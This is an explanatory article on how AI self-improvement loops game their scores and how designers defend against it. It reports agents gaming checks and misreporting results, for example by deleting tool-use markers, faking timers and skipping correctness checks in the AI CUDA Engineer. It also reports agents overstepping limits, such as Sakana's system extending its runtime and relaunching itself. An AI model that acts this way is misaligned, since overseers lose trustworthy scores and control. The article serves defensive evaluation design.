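# Hidden tests and isolated scoring code as defenses against gaming in self-improvement loops

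## What is a self-improvement loop, and how can its score be gamed?

A self-improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change to a program or an AI agent, scores the result automatically, and keeps or discards the change. Engineers use these loops to search for better algorithms, speed up code for graphics processors (GPUs), and, increasingly, rewrite the software that turns a language model into a working agent. A run can go through hundreds of changes, most of which no person reads, so the score almost entirely determines which ones are kept. A change that exploits a flaw in the score is kept just as a good idea would be, and later changes build on it.

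Gaming means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Researchers also call it reward hacking, specification gaming or objective hacking. Most defenses try to keep the agent from manipulating the score. Designers may put the scoring code where the agent cannot edit it, hide some of the tests, check answers with an exact program when the problem allows it, or score the winner again on new tasks.

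### The parts of a loop

In this setting, an agent is a language model together with its harness, the code around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a search procedure. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes loops that rewrite only the harness and leave the model's weights unchanged.

Each round starts when a proposer, usually a language model, reads the current version and the logs of earlier runs and writes a change. The new version is called a candidate. The proposer may edit only the editable region, meaning the files or marked blocks of code that the designers allow it to change.

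The evaluator, which includes code, data and a procedure, scores the candidate. For a bug-repair agent, it includes the broken projects, the tests that show whether a bug is gone, and the rule for adding up results. Constraint code runs alongside the evaluator and enforces limits on time, money, permissions and network access, but does not compute a score. If the goal is precise enough, the evaluator can be an exact checker, a program that decides mechanically whether an answer meets a stated condition. Otherwise, designers sometimes use a model judge, a language model that grades the output.

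A fixed rule, called an acceptance gate, then decides whether the change stays. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest version, which most current methods share. This gate compares the current harness with the candidates proposed from it and keeps the one with the highest measured score, averaged over all tasks and repeated runs. Stricter gates add conditions. In a small bug-repair experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, one candidate raised the number of turns an agent could take from 12 to 18. The gate rejected it because it did worse on a separate validation set and exceeded a cap on computing cost, even though it did much better on the development tasks. Some loops keep a single current version, while others store many in an archive and let later rounds branch from any of them.

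Ordinary testing scores a finished product once. In a loop, as Xia and colleagues point out, each round's candidates depend on earlier rounds' scores on the same tasks, so the design gradually comes to reflect details of those particular tasks. Designers often respond by using two scores. The agent sees a public score while it works. A private score, used to select or report results, comes from a hidden (or held-out) test set that the working agent cannot see. Fresh tasks go further than a hidden set because they are created or collected after the loop has picked its winner, so the loop has never used them.

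### Improving an artifact and improving the agent

Some loops improve an artifact, while the agent that produces it stays the same from round to round. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms, works this way, as does a loop that tunes a GPU kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor). The product is code that anyone can run and test elsewhere.

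Other loops rewrite the agent itself. Suppose one rewrites a coding agent and scores every version on the same 100 bug-repair tasks. For each task, the agent gets a software project with a reported bug and edits the code. The evaluator then runs the project's tests and counts the task as solved if they pass. The first agent solves 40 tasks. Dozens of rounds later, the best version solves 55.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a real system of this kind. It starts from one simple agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In every iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent is first tested on 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source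 Python projects. Agents that still work are tested on 50 more tasks, and the strongest on 200 in all. After 80 iterations, the score had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents could not modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Gaming is harder to contain when a loop rewrites the agent, because the candidate is a program that has tools and runs commands during its own evaluation. Its descendants also inherit any bad behavior, and they write the next round of changes.

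### Four routes to a false gain

The rise from 40 solved tasks to 55 could reflect real improvement, but it could also happen in four ways that leave the agent no better at repairing bugs. None of the four requires the agent to intend to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a mismatch between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. In its background notes to that work, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, judges whether something is cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model may have understood.

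**Changing the evaluator.** Evaluator tampering is a change to the code or records that produce the score. The candidate might edit the results file, or disable the check that a broken program fails. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from inventing tool calls, which means writing out a command and its supposed output without running anything. Their code inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and a checker then looked for copies of those markers in the model's own text. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they saw such gaming more often when they did not. But the agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers, and without markers the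 checker could not detect invented tool calls.

Tampering may be common in loops that rewrite agents, though the rates are uncertain. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to audit the published records of four such systems. It flagged at least one edit in 18% of iterations for the least affected system and 85% for the most affected, with the Darwin Gödel Machine at 63%. In a calibration test with planted edits, the same auditor caught 75% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. A single iteration can contain many edits, which makes at least one false flag more likely. The audit also counts faults such as incomplete records, which don't necessarily raise a score. In the two longest-running systems, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent, which is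 more worrying than the rates.

**Reading the answers.** Leakage is access to hidden answers or test data, through files, project history or the web. Bug-repair benchmarks are prone to it because they use real bugs that somebody has already fixed. NIST describes agents that found information about later versions of the code in a project's git history, the stored record of its changes. When Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's own logs for SWE-bench Verified, they found that at least 0.1% of runs had succeeded by fetching newer code and at least 0.2% by disabling checks. These rates are small, but they come from one-off evaluations. In a self-improvement loop, if one candidate's instructions happen to include searching the project history, it solves more tasks, the gate keeps it, and later agents all inherit the trick. Hidden tests don't prevent this, because a copied fix passes them too.

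**Fitting the particular tests.** The agent may repair all 55 bugs by itself and still be no better than before at repairing a new one, because its prompts might have accumulated advice that suits the projects in the test set. Chance alone can also raise the score. If fifty candidates each had a 50% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, the best would score about 61, and the gate would record an improvement of 11 points.

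Xia and colleagues measured how well such gains carry over to other tasks. Unrestricted evolution on a set of legal tasks raised the score on those tasks from 89.4 to 92.8. On other tasks from the same benchmark, which the loop had never used, the score rose from 86.9 to 88.9. On three different benchmarks of office work, it rose only from 39.7 to 40.3. A hidden test set drawn from the same benchmark would therefore have shown most of the gain. Two of the four earlier methods they compared slightly lowered the agent's score on the three office-work benchmarks.

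Repeated attempts can also look like progress. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a loop on 89 command-line tasks and let it use the test results. With one attempt per task, the rewritten agents averaged 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the loop reached 79.0%, compared with 82.0% for five tries with the original agent.

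**Satisfying a score that omits part of the goal.** Here the agent does get better at what the evaluator measures, on new tasks as well as old ones, but the evaluator leaves out something its designers care about. In bug repair, automated tests leave out a lot. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written fixes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the same reviewers accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the bug. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and the newest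 model in the study dates from late 2025.

Each way of gaming the score needs its own defense. For example, isolating the scoring code doesn't fix a score that measures too little, and hidden tests don't stop a candidate from overwriting the results file.

| Route | In the 100-task example | Defense aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the evaluator | The candidate marks unsolved tasks as solved | Scoring code, constraint code and records outside the editable region, where the candidate cannot write |
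| Reading the answers | The candidate copies the fix from the project's history | No history, answer files or open network access in the candidate's workspace |
| Fitting the particular tests | The candidate's prompts suit these 100 tasks and no others | A hidden test set for selection; fresh tasks for the final score |
| Satisfying an incomplete score | Fixes pass the tests but break other code | An exact checker where the goal is precise; otherwise broader tests or human review |

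### How common gaming is

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often a loop's gains are false. Four researchers at the company Weco AI wrote it for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) include its full text as an appendix to their later work, *SpecBench*. Despite the title, the loops in the study improve artifacts, meaning the agent stays fixed and only the code it writes changes. At each step, the agent edited the code, ran the public evaluation and used the public scores to choose which version to build on. The researchers used a private score to check which gains were real.

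The experiment used 43 tasks from KernelBench, where models write faster GPU kernels, and 10 from ALE-Bench, where they write programs that find good solutions to scheduling, packing and similar problems. On KernelBench, the public score measured how fast the kernel ran alone, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with the kernel built in. On ALE-Bench, the public score covered a few test cases and the private score covered the full set. Three leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each worked for 100 steps per run, with three runs per task in each of five configurations.

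Overall, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs improved the public score without improving the private one. This happened with every model. Without any intervention, the KernelBench rate ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but on ALE-Bench GPT-5.1-Codex had the higher rate of the two.

These figures include all false gains, not just deliberate tricks. Some kernels exploited the test, for instance by working only for a narrow range of input sizes. But the study also counts a kernel as hacking if its private run failed, or if it is faster by itself but makes no measurable difference to a full training run. The KernelBench rate therefore mostly reflects a score that omits part of the goal, while the ALE-Bench rate reflects something closer to fitting the particular tests.

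On KernelBench, the problem grew from 26.4% at step 10 of the search to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract describes this figure as the percentage of reward hacking, while the results section describes it as the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a real one. The second description fits more easily with the overall hacking rate of 73.8%, because the gap can be smaller than the hacking rate but never larger. On either reading, extra steps increased public gains faster than real ones. A later study, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), used a similar kernel test on agents that a loop had rewritten and found that the hacking rate fell from earlier agents to later ones.

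Zhao and colleagues also asked the agents to criticize their own work. At certain points, the model was shown the history of code changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, the warning was added to its later prompts. On KernelBench, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when every new public record triggered a review, and to 61.5% when reviews came at random after 15% of steps. Reviews after 10% or 20% of steps brought no improvement, and there is no obvious reason why 15% should work better. On ALE-Bench, the rate went from 44.1% to between 39.8% and 64.8%, depending on when reviews happened. The worst result came from reviewing every new record, which had worked best on KernelBench. With only ten ALE-Bench tasks, the smaller differences may be noise. The reviews also did not change the selection rule, so a candidate that gamed the public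 score could still win the round.

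## Which code must the agent be unable to edit?

Designers can defend against a particular kind of gaming more reliably by removing the access it needs than by asking the agent whether it is gaming the score, because asking leaves it free to continue. Write access to the evaluator, read access to the evaluator, and read access to the answers each allow a different kind of false gain.

### Writing, reading and seeing the answers

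An agent that can write to the evaluator can change the code that computes its score. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a large and mostly harmless change to a harness includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. Removing write access blocks edits like this, but the agent can still exploit weaknesses the evaluator already has.

Reading the evaluator makes those weaknesses easier to find. The agent may notice that the scoring code tests only small inputs, or counts a run as successful whenever a certain word appears in the log, and write a candidate that exploits this. Hiding the code makes such exploits harder but not impossible, because every score the agent receives reveals something about how the evaluator works. Hiding the code also makes the task instructions more important, since they must describe success well enough that the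 agent can do honest work without reading the scoring code.

Answers can leak even when the evaluator is locked and hidden. In machine learning, the answers are usually the test set's labels, the correct output for each example. An agent that trains its model on those labels gets a high score even though the evaluator works as designed. Blocking access to the test data prevents this, but it doesn't stop an agent from editing the line that reports the accuracy.

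A loop that rewrites agents has to control access at two points, because one agent works on the scored tasks and a model then uses the results to propose the next agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt that the Darwin Gödel Machine used for the second step. It contains the benchmark's private tests for a task and their results. The agent working on the task never receives those tests, but the model proposing its successor does, and the loop may score the successor on the same task. The prompt includes an instruction to propose an improvement that isn't specific to any one bug report or project. If the model ignores that instruction, details of the tests can pass into the next agent even though every file permission is correct.

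### What belongs outside the editable region

The evaluator is usually more than one file. Wang and colleagues divide a loop into execution (running a candidate), evaluation (scoring it), selection (keeping or rejecting it), recording (storing versions and results) and propagation (passing code, memory or records to later rounds). An agent can tamper with any of the five, so locking only the scoring function leaves the others exposed.

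The agent must be unable to edit the scoring code or anything that code depends on, such as the program that reads the test output and the settings that control it. It must also be unable to edit the test data, including the list of tasks. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and can delete 20 of those it fails, it can raise its score to 50% without changing the scoring code.

Logs are easier to overlook. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted the tool-use markers changed only the code that wrote the log, not the checker. The edit looked like routine tidying because it replaced the markers with a new record format that held much the same information, under a comment about using structured data.

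In the same run, Zhang and colleagues found another agent that scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without gaming the check. Its methods included deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. A gate that kept only the highest score would have selected the false solution instead. Hiding the checking functions made such gaming rarer but could not protect the markers, and the code that wrote them was in effect part of the evaluator. It would have been safer if the process that runs each tool had kept the record, outside the agent's own code.

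Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing scoring scripts, tests and logs where the agent can't write to them, outside its workspace. They also recommend append-only logs, in which existing entries can't be changed. They cite an audit of commercial coding tools which found that agents could alter or delete the local records of their own actions.

The agent should also be unable to edit the acceptance gate and the stored scores of earlier candidates. Otherwise it could game the loop without touching the metric, by lowering the threshold for acceptance or raising its own recorded score. Stored scores can also become misleading without tampering. If designers tighten the permissions partway through a run, older candidates keep scores they earned under looser rules, so Shah and Kathrotia advise retesting them.

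### Marked blocks and integrity checks

A single file can contain both editable and fixed code. In AlphaEvolve, designers mark the blocks that the model may rewrite, and the rest of the program is supposed to stay the same. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends checking each candidate to verify that the fixed code is unchanged.

The strictest check compares everything outside the marked blocks with the original, byte for byte, and rejects the candidate if even a space differs. For whole files, a program can instead compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the contents that change with almost any edit. Google Cloud also suggests comparing syntax trees, which represent the structure of code and ignore comments and spacing. This tolerates harmless reformatting, but there is rarely a good reason to reformat protected code.

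The trusted original and the program that compares the agent's version with it must also be outside the editable region. Designers can avoid the comparison by copying only the marked block into a clean copy of the program, which discards any edits elsewhere before scoring.

An agent can change how the scoring code behaves without editing its text. Python lets a running program replace functions elsewhere in the software, so code inside a permitted block could swap out the scoring function after the check has passed. Google Cloud's guide therefore advises rejecting candidates that use certain features, including direct access to the operating system and commands that execute text as code. It also advises putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. However, a list of forbidden features can easily miss some, and running the candidate in a separate process gives stronger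 protection.

### Limits on time, money and permissions

Constraint code affects what a score means, because a candidate that gives itself twice as much time may solve more tasks without being any better at them.

An early case involved the AI Scientist, an automated research system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in August 2024. According to the company's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, when some experiments hit a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana's paper, quoted in the commentary *danger ai scientist danger*, also describes a run in which the system's code kept relaunching itself until someone intervened, and another in which it saved nearly a terabyte of intermediate results.

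It is unclear whether Sakana's system changed the time limit that was enforced on its experiments or only a timer inside its own experiment script. The company's screenshots appear to show changes to that script, which the system was supposed to edit. In the code Sakana released, a separate file enforces the limit, although an earlier version of the software could have worked differently. The safe arrangement is the one in the released code, where rewriting the experiment doesn't change how long it may run.

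A loop that can edit the agent's budget may raise it, as happened in Shah and Kathrotia's bug-repair experiment. The cap on an agent's turns was in one of four editable files, and a loop without acceptance checks raised it from 12 to 28. Average token use rose from about 115,000 per task (a token is a word or part of one) to about 452,000, and one attempt used more than 2.8 million. The resulting agent solved 17 of 40 held-out tasks, up from 2 for the starting version.

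A second loop changed one file at a time and had to keep its agent under 110,000 tokens per task. That agent solved 16 of the 40 tasks at about 47,000 tokens each, still with 12 turns. The first loop broke no rule by raising the cap, so this isn't gaming in the strict sense. But anyone who compared the two agents only by tasks solved would have chosen the one that used almost ten times as many tokens. The second loop's gate rejected a rise to 18 turns, and the loop could not edit that gate.

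Permissions need the same treatment. Shah and Kathrotia require that a modified agent never have wider access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. Code has to enforce such rules, because written instructions may have little effect. In their experiment, one version of the loop could only add advice to a text file. Its first rule told the agent never to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from a project that the loop had not used, the agent finished this way 6 times, compared with 3 times before the rule existed. These numbers are small, but the agent plainly did not always follow the rule. The agent from the gated loop, whose code checked for such a change before letting it finish, never finished this way on those tasks.

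A constraint can also fail because designers express it as a penalty. Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a constraint if the objective has the form

objective = score − *w* × penalty

where *w* is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one program scores 80 and respects a memory limit, while another scores 95 and exceeds the limit by 10 units. With *w* = 1, the second program wins by 85 to 80. With *w* = 2 it falls to 75 and loses, but a third program that scores 120 with the same violation would win with 100. Google Cloud suggests raising the weight substantially and, if the problem continues, adding an instruction that violating solutions are invalid. If the limit is absolute, the evaluator can simply refuse to score a candidate that exceeds it, and no choice of weight matters.

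### Testing the locks separately

A benchmark published in March 2026 tested write protection and answer protection, separately and together, on agents doing machine-learning engineering. In each episode, an agent received a fresh workspace, edited a model's training code, and reported a test metric. The researchers recorded which files the agent changed or opened, and compared its reported metric with one from a clean copy of the evaluator.

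The benchmark has three tasks and four access regimes, and the researchers ran it with two language models. They first scripted an attacker to tamper with the evaluator and read the held-out data, and ran 120 scripted episodes for each regime and model. In these episodes, each defense blocked only the attack it was built for.

| Access regime | Evaluator tampering | Leakage of test data |
|---|---|---|
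| Agent can edit and read everything | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Evaluator locked with a hash check | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Test data blocked during training | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Both defenses together | Blocked | Blocked |

A scripted attack shows that an exploit is possible but not how often an agent would try it, so the researchers also let the language models work without a script. These agents never tried to read the test data. They tried to tamper with the evaluator in half the episodes, and locking the evaluator eliminated the tampering.

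That 50% figure is a poor guide to how often agents tamper in general. A rate of exactly half for one attack and exactly zero for the other looks more like a fixed pattern than a set of independent decisions. Perhaps one of two agent types edited the evaluator every time and the other never did, in which case the rate would mostly reflect how many episodes each type ran. The models were also small. One, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters and is far less capable than the models that run current self-improvement loops. A small model may edit the scoring file because it is confused about which file to change, but this damages the score as much as deliberate tampering would.

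More capable models have shown much lower rates elsewhere. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tool-use tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping verification, working out answers from nearby metadata, and tampering with functions used in the evaluation. The models took shortcuts at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (a DeepSeek model). These rates cover several kinds of shortcut, so the rate of evaluator tampering alone can't be higher and is probably lower.

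Even a low rate of tampering adds up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 1% chance of a successful tampering edit, a run of 100 rounds would have a 63% chance of at least one.

In the March benchmark, locking the evaluator increased the median running time for unscripted agents by 25% to 31%, depending on the model. The extra time went into checking files and computing the trusted metric. In control runs without attempted attacks, the full set of defenses added only about 2% to the running time. The benchmark's tasks and models were small, so these percentages may not carry over to loops in which each evaluation takes hours.

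A mismatch between the reported and trusted scores doesn't prove tampering. In control runs where the agent could edit everything, the two scores differed in 5.8% of episodes for TinyLlama and 3.3% for the Qwen model. The researchers classed these mismatches as inconclusive, and they found no false accusations of tampering in any regime.

Even the combined defenses left gaps. The researchers logged file access from inside the agent's own process, so they could miss files that the agent opened through another program. A hash check also can't detect a trick that distorts the metric without changing the evaluator's files.

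### Should an agent be able to edit its own evaluator?

Some researchers see fixed parts as a limitation. In the Hyperagents system, which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes form a single program, and the agent can rewrite both. Many earlier systems kept the proposing code fixed, so progress depended on how well people had designed it. Adding another layer to improve that code would leave the same problem in the new layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its own evaluation and its rule for choosing parents.

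They also want this for a practical reason. Improvement in their experiments leveled off within a few hundred iterations, and they suggest the fixed tasks and evaluation may be partly responsible. Mistakes in a fixed evaluator also persist, and if it leaves out something important, the loop cannot add it.

A score can't show improvement if the agent being scored can change the evaluator. Suppose an agent goes from 40 solved tasks to 55 after editing both its tools and its evaluator. The score alone can't show how much of the gain came from each edit. An acceptance gate that selects for higher scores would also favor lenient evaluators over strict ones, even if no agent set out to cheat.

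In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the agent can't change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the total number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers say they fixed these for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming and to make runs comparable. The agent may change its prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow, as well as how it reads model output and how often it calls the language model, within a time limit for each iteration.

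In a side experiment, the researchers made the rule for choosing parents editable. The system started by picking parents at random, and the newest agent could rewrite the rule. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a standard method that balances high-scoring parents against less explored ones. The median test score, averaged over reviewing research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, was 0.491, compared with 0.428 with random selection throughout and 0.532 with the rule the researchers designed by hand. None of the differences was statistically significant.

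The experiment therefore shows that agents can write a sensible selection rule, but it gives no evidence that letting them do so improves results. It also provides little evidence about editable evaluators, because the evaluator stayed fixed. Choosing parents is less dangerous than setting scores, but an agent that writes the selection rule could still favor its own descendants. Designers who let agents write the rule would need to check for this.

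A fixed evaluator doesn't prevent gaming in the rest of the loop. When Wang and colleagues audited published Hyperagents runs, their model auditor flagged at least one edit in 73.6% of iterations. That figure is as uncertain as the auditor's others, but some of the code the agents could edit does influence later rounds. In one run, the agents built a performance tracker and a memory file with conclusions about which versions had worked best. A false entry there wouldn't change the official score, but it could mislead the agent that plans the next change.

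Zhang and colleagues accept that every working system has some fixed boundary, even if it consists only of the hardware, the execution environment and the objective. They describe making more components editable as future work. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine paper instead raises the possibility of a permanently unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system. The Infinity Machine, another self-improving system, has a fixed kernel.

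Designers can still revise the evaluator between runs when they find a flaw, even though the agent can't edit it. Earlier scores are then no longer comparable with new ones, so the designers need to run the archived agents again and score both old and new agents with the revised version.

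## How can a candidate be run without touching its own score?

Making the evaluator read-only protects the scoring code on disk, but the evaluator still has to run the candidate. If it loads the candidate's code into its own process (a running program with its own memory), the two share that memory, a clock and an output channel. The candidate's code can then replace a scoring function in memory, interfere with the timer, or print a line that looks like a result, all without changing any files.

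Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that KernelBench timed kernels with an ordinary Python function, which code in the same process can replace. A false timer can make an unoptimized kernel appear infinitely fast. They suggest checking the timer for changes or moving the timing to a process that the agent can't modify.

### Separating the run from the score

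Suppose the candidate is a program that plans delivery routes. A safer evaluator starts a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, the network and other programs. It copies in the candidate and a list of addresses, but no scoring code, expected answers or earlier scores. Software outside the sandbox enforces time and memory limits. When the candidate finishes, the evaluator copies out only its answer (the order of the stops), then deletes the sandbox so that nothing left behind can affect the next run.

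A second process, which never loads the candidate's code, then scores the answer. It has to read the answer as plain data, because opening some file formats can run code. It checks that the route visits every address and calculates the length itself, ignoring any length the candidate reports. It then saves the score in a database that the candidate has no password for.

Users of Google's AlphaEvolve service build their own evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the evaluator collects each candidate with a lock token, runs the candidate in an isolated environment, and returns the score with the same token. The token is meant to keep two workers from scoring the same program, but it also protects the recorded score from the candidate if only the scoring process holds the token. Google recommends stopping any candidate after at most 30 minutes and giving it a severe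 penalty score, such as −100,000. It also recommends testing the evaluator on deliberately broken programs before the search begins.

The scorer can also run on a different machine. In one GPU task from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), each agent sends a single file to a remote judge and can't run GPU code locally. The judge keeps the best valid version and grades it again at the end.

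### Why GPU kernels are harder

A separate process can check a delivery route after the candidate's code finishes, but a GPU kernel is scored on its running time, which the evaluator can measure only while the untrusted code runs. Timing the kernel from outside the candidate's process is safer, but the measurement then includes starting the process and moving data, which can take far longer than a kernel that runs for a millisecond.

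The evaluator must also confirm that the kernel is correct. It usually runs a slower reference program on the same inputs, checks that the two outputs match within a tolerance, and then times the kernel over many repetitions. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several ways this procedure can give false results. Some kernels do nothing, but pass because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the reference's correct answer. Others do their work outside the period or queue that the timer covers, or call an existing library instead of computing the result themselves.

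Designers can block some of these exploits directly. The evaluator in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so the candidate can't be allocated the same memory. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

The reference program needs protection too, because the reported speedup is usually

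speedup = reference time ÷ candidate time

and a candidate can raise it by slowing down the reference. One attacking agent in Zhong and colleagues' experiments did this and got a reported speedup of 93,862. Running the reference in its own process closes that route.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, which combines many of these measures. The benchmark compiles and runs each submission in its own subprocess, with a 300-second timeout and a fixed GPU clock speed. Each of three trials has 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs. Before every timed run, the evaluator clears the GPU's cache and copies the inputs to new memory addresses, so a kernel can't use an input's address to find and return a stored result.

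The subprocess mainly prevents one submission from affecting the next. The reference outputs come from outside it, but the evaluator passes them to the worker that runs the candidate, and the timing functions appear to run there too. The evaluator therefore checks that those functions are still at their original memory addresses, counts the candidate's threads, and waits for any hidden work to finish. A language model reads every submission for subtler tricks, and a person reviews any solution that might become a new baseline.

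When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimizing agents on the benchmark, they flagged 14.5% of submissions for gaming. The tricks included hiding work from the timer, reusing results saved during the correctness check, and tampering with the timing functions. Some of the defenses also restrict honest programs. For example, the evaluator bans parallel queues of GPU work, which some legitimate kernels use. The researchers accept this because large-language-model kernels usually gain little from such queues.

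### Comparing the score with the hardware's limit

An evaluator can catch some false times without knowing how the candidate produced them. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100. This takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations. The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the calculation, so the minimum total time is still 0.138 milliseconds. If the measured time is 0.05 milliseconds, something is wrong.

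However, a false time of 0.2 milliseconds would still pass. The limit can also be wrong for some inputs. Lin and colleagues calculate theirs from the size of the data, not its values, so a kernel that uses repeated values to save work might legitimately beat it. They treat such a result as a reason to review both the kernel and the limit.

### The AI CUDA Engineer correction

Sakana AI learned how much this matters in February 2025, when it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a loop that writes GPU kernels and improves them through repeated selection. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as the standard PyTorch versions on 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few operations appeared to run 50 times faster or more.

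Outside analysts could not confirm the claimed speedups. Within days, Sakana AI said its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to a statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) remarked that the system had essentially graded its own work.

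Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results showed real gains closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The original median gain of 52% fell in that range, so the correction mostly affected the largest reported gains. But the median was also unreliable because it may have included invalid kernels. The system also used saved successful kernels as examples when writing new ones, so a kernel wrongly counted as successful could have influenced later candidates.

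Sakana's project page now presents a revised system and a new benchmark, robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that existing kernel benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and test too narrow a range of conditions. Robust-kbench varies those conditions, and the revised system uses language models to help filter out incorrect kernels.

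### KernelGuard and automated attacks

KernelGuard, presented at a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, looks for gaming in submissions to live competitions on KernelBot, a platform where people and coding agents submit GPU kernels and can read the evaluation code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report exploits ranging from manipulated timers to physically impossible speeds.

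KernelGuard has three layers. The first uses fixed rules, initially written by experts, to search the code for known tricks. The second compares the reported speed with a cautious estimate of what the hardware can do. The third is a language model that uses tools to investigate submissions. When the model finds a new trick with high confidence, the finding becomes a fixed rule, which takes less compute to run and is easier to inspect.

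In three competitions for AMD hardware, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks before KernelGuard's introduction, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. This large drop doesn't show what share of hacks KernelGuard catches, because nobody can count the hacks that went unnoticed. Some participants may also have stopped trying to hack once they knew about the checks. According to PyPI's *KernelGuard* page, the software's stricter mode for reviewers catches more hacks, but such a mode would normally flag more honest code too.

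Zhong and colleagues instead try to find exploits before anyone uses them. One language model attacks the evaluator, a second patches it, and a solver checks that the patched evaluator still accepts legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, the success rate of 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to 0%. The new defenses included separate processes for the reference and the candidate, stricter timing, and unpredictable random inputs.

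At first, the final evaluator also rejected every honest solution in the test. A patch had blocked the standard method for loading custom kernels, and nobody noticed because the researchers, to save time, had used one fixed reference program as the solver, which never used that method. They then relaxed two defenses, one of which ran each trial in its own subprocess and broke some legitimate uses of NVIDIA's math library. After these changes, the evaluator accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts and 92% of another's, and still blocked every attack.

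The method worked less well on Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, where patching lowered the success rate of known exploits from 50% to 39%. The loop can patch only exploits its attacker finds, and human researchers had devised the ones in this test.

### Google's checks on suspicious programs

Google Cloud recommends two lightweight checks on how an AlphaEvolve candidate runs, in addition to the search for forbidden commands. All three are heuristics, so they can miss a false result or reject a legitimate program.

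| Check | What it looks for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate twice on the same input | Outputs that depend on chance | A stored answer is the same both times; honest parallel code may differ slightly in rounding |
| Flag a run that ends within microseconds | An answer written into the code | The program can wait before answering; some honest programs are that fast |
| Search the code for forbidden commands | Attempts to reach the operating system or change other code | The list may miss a command; some banned commands have honest uses |

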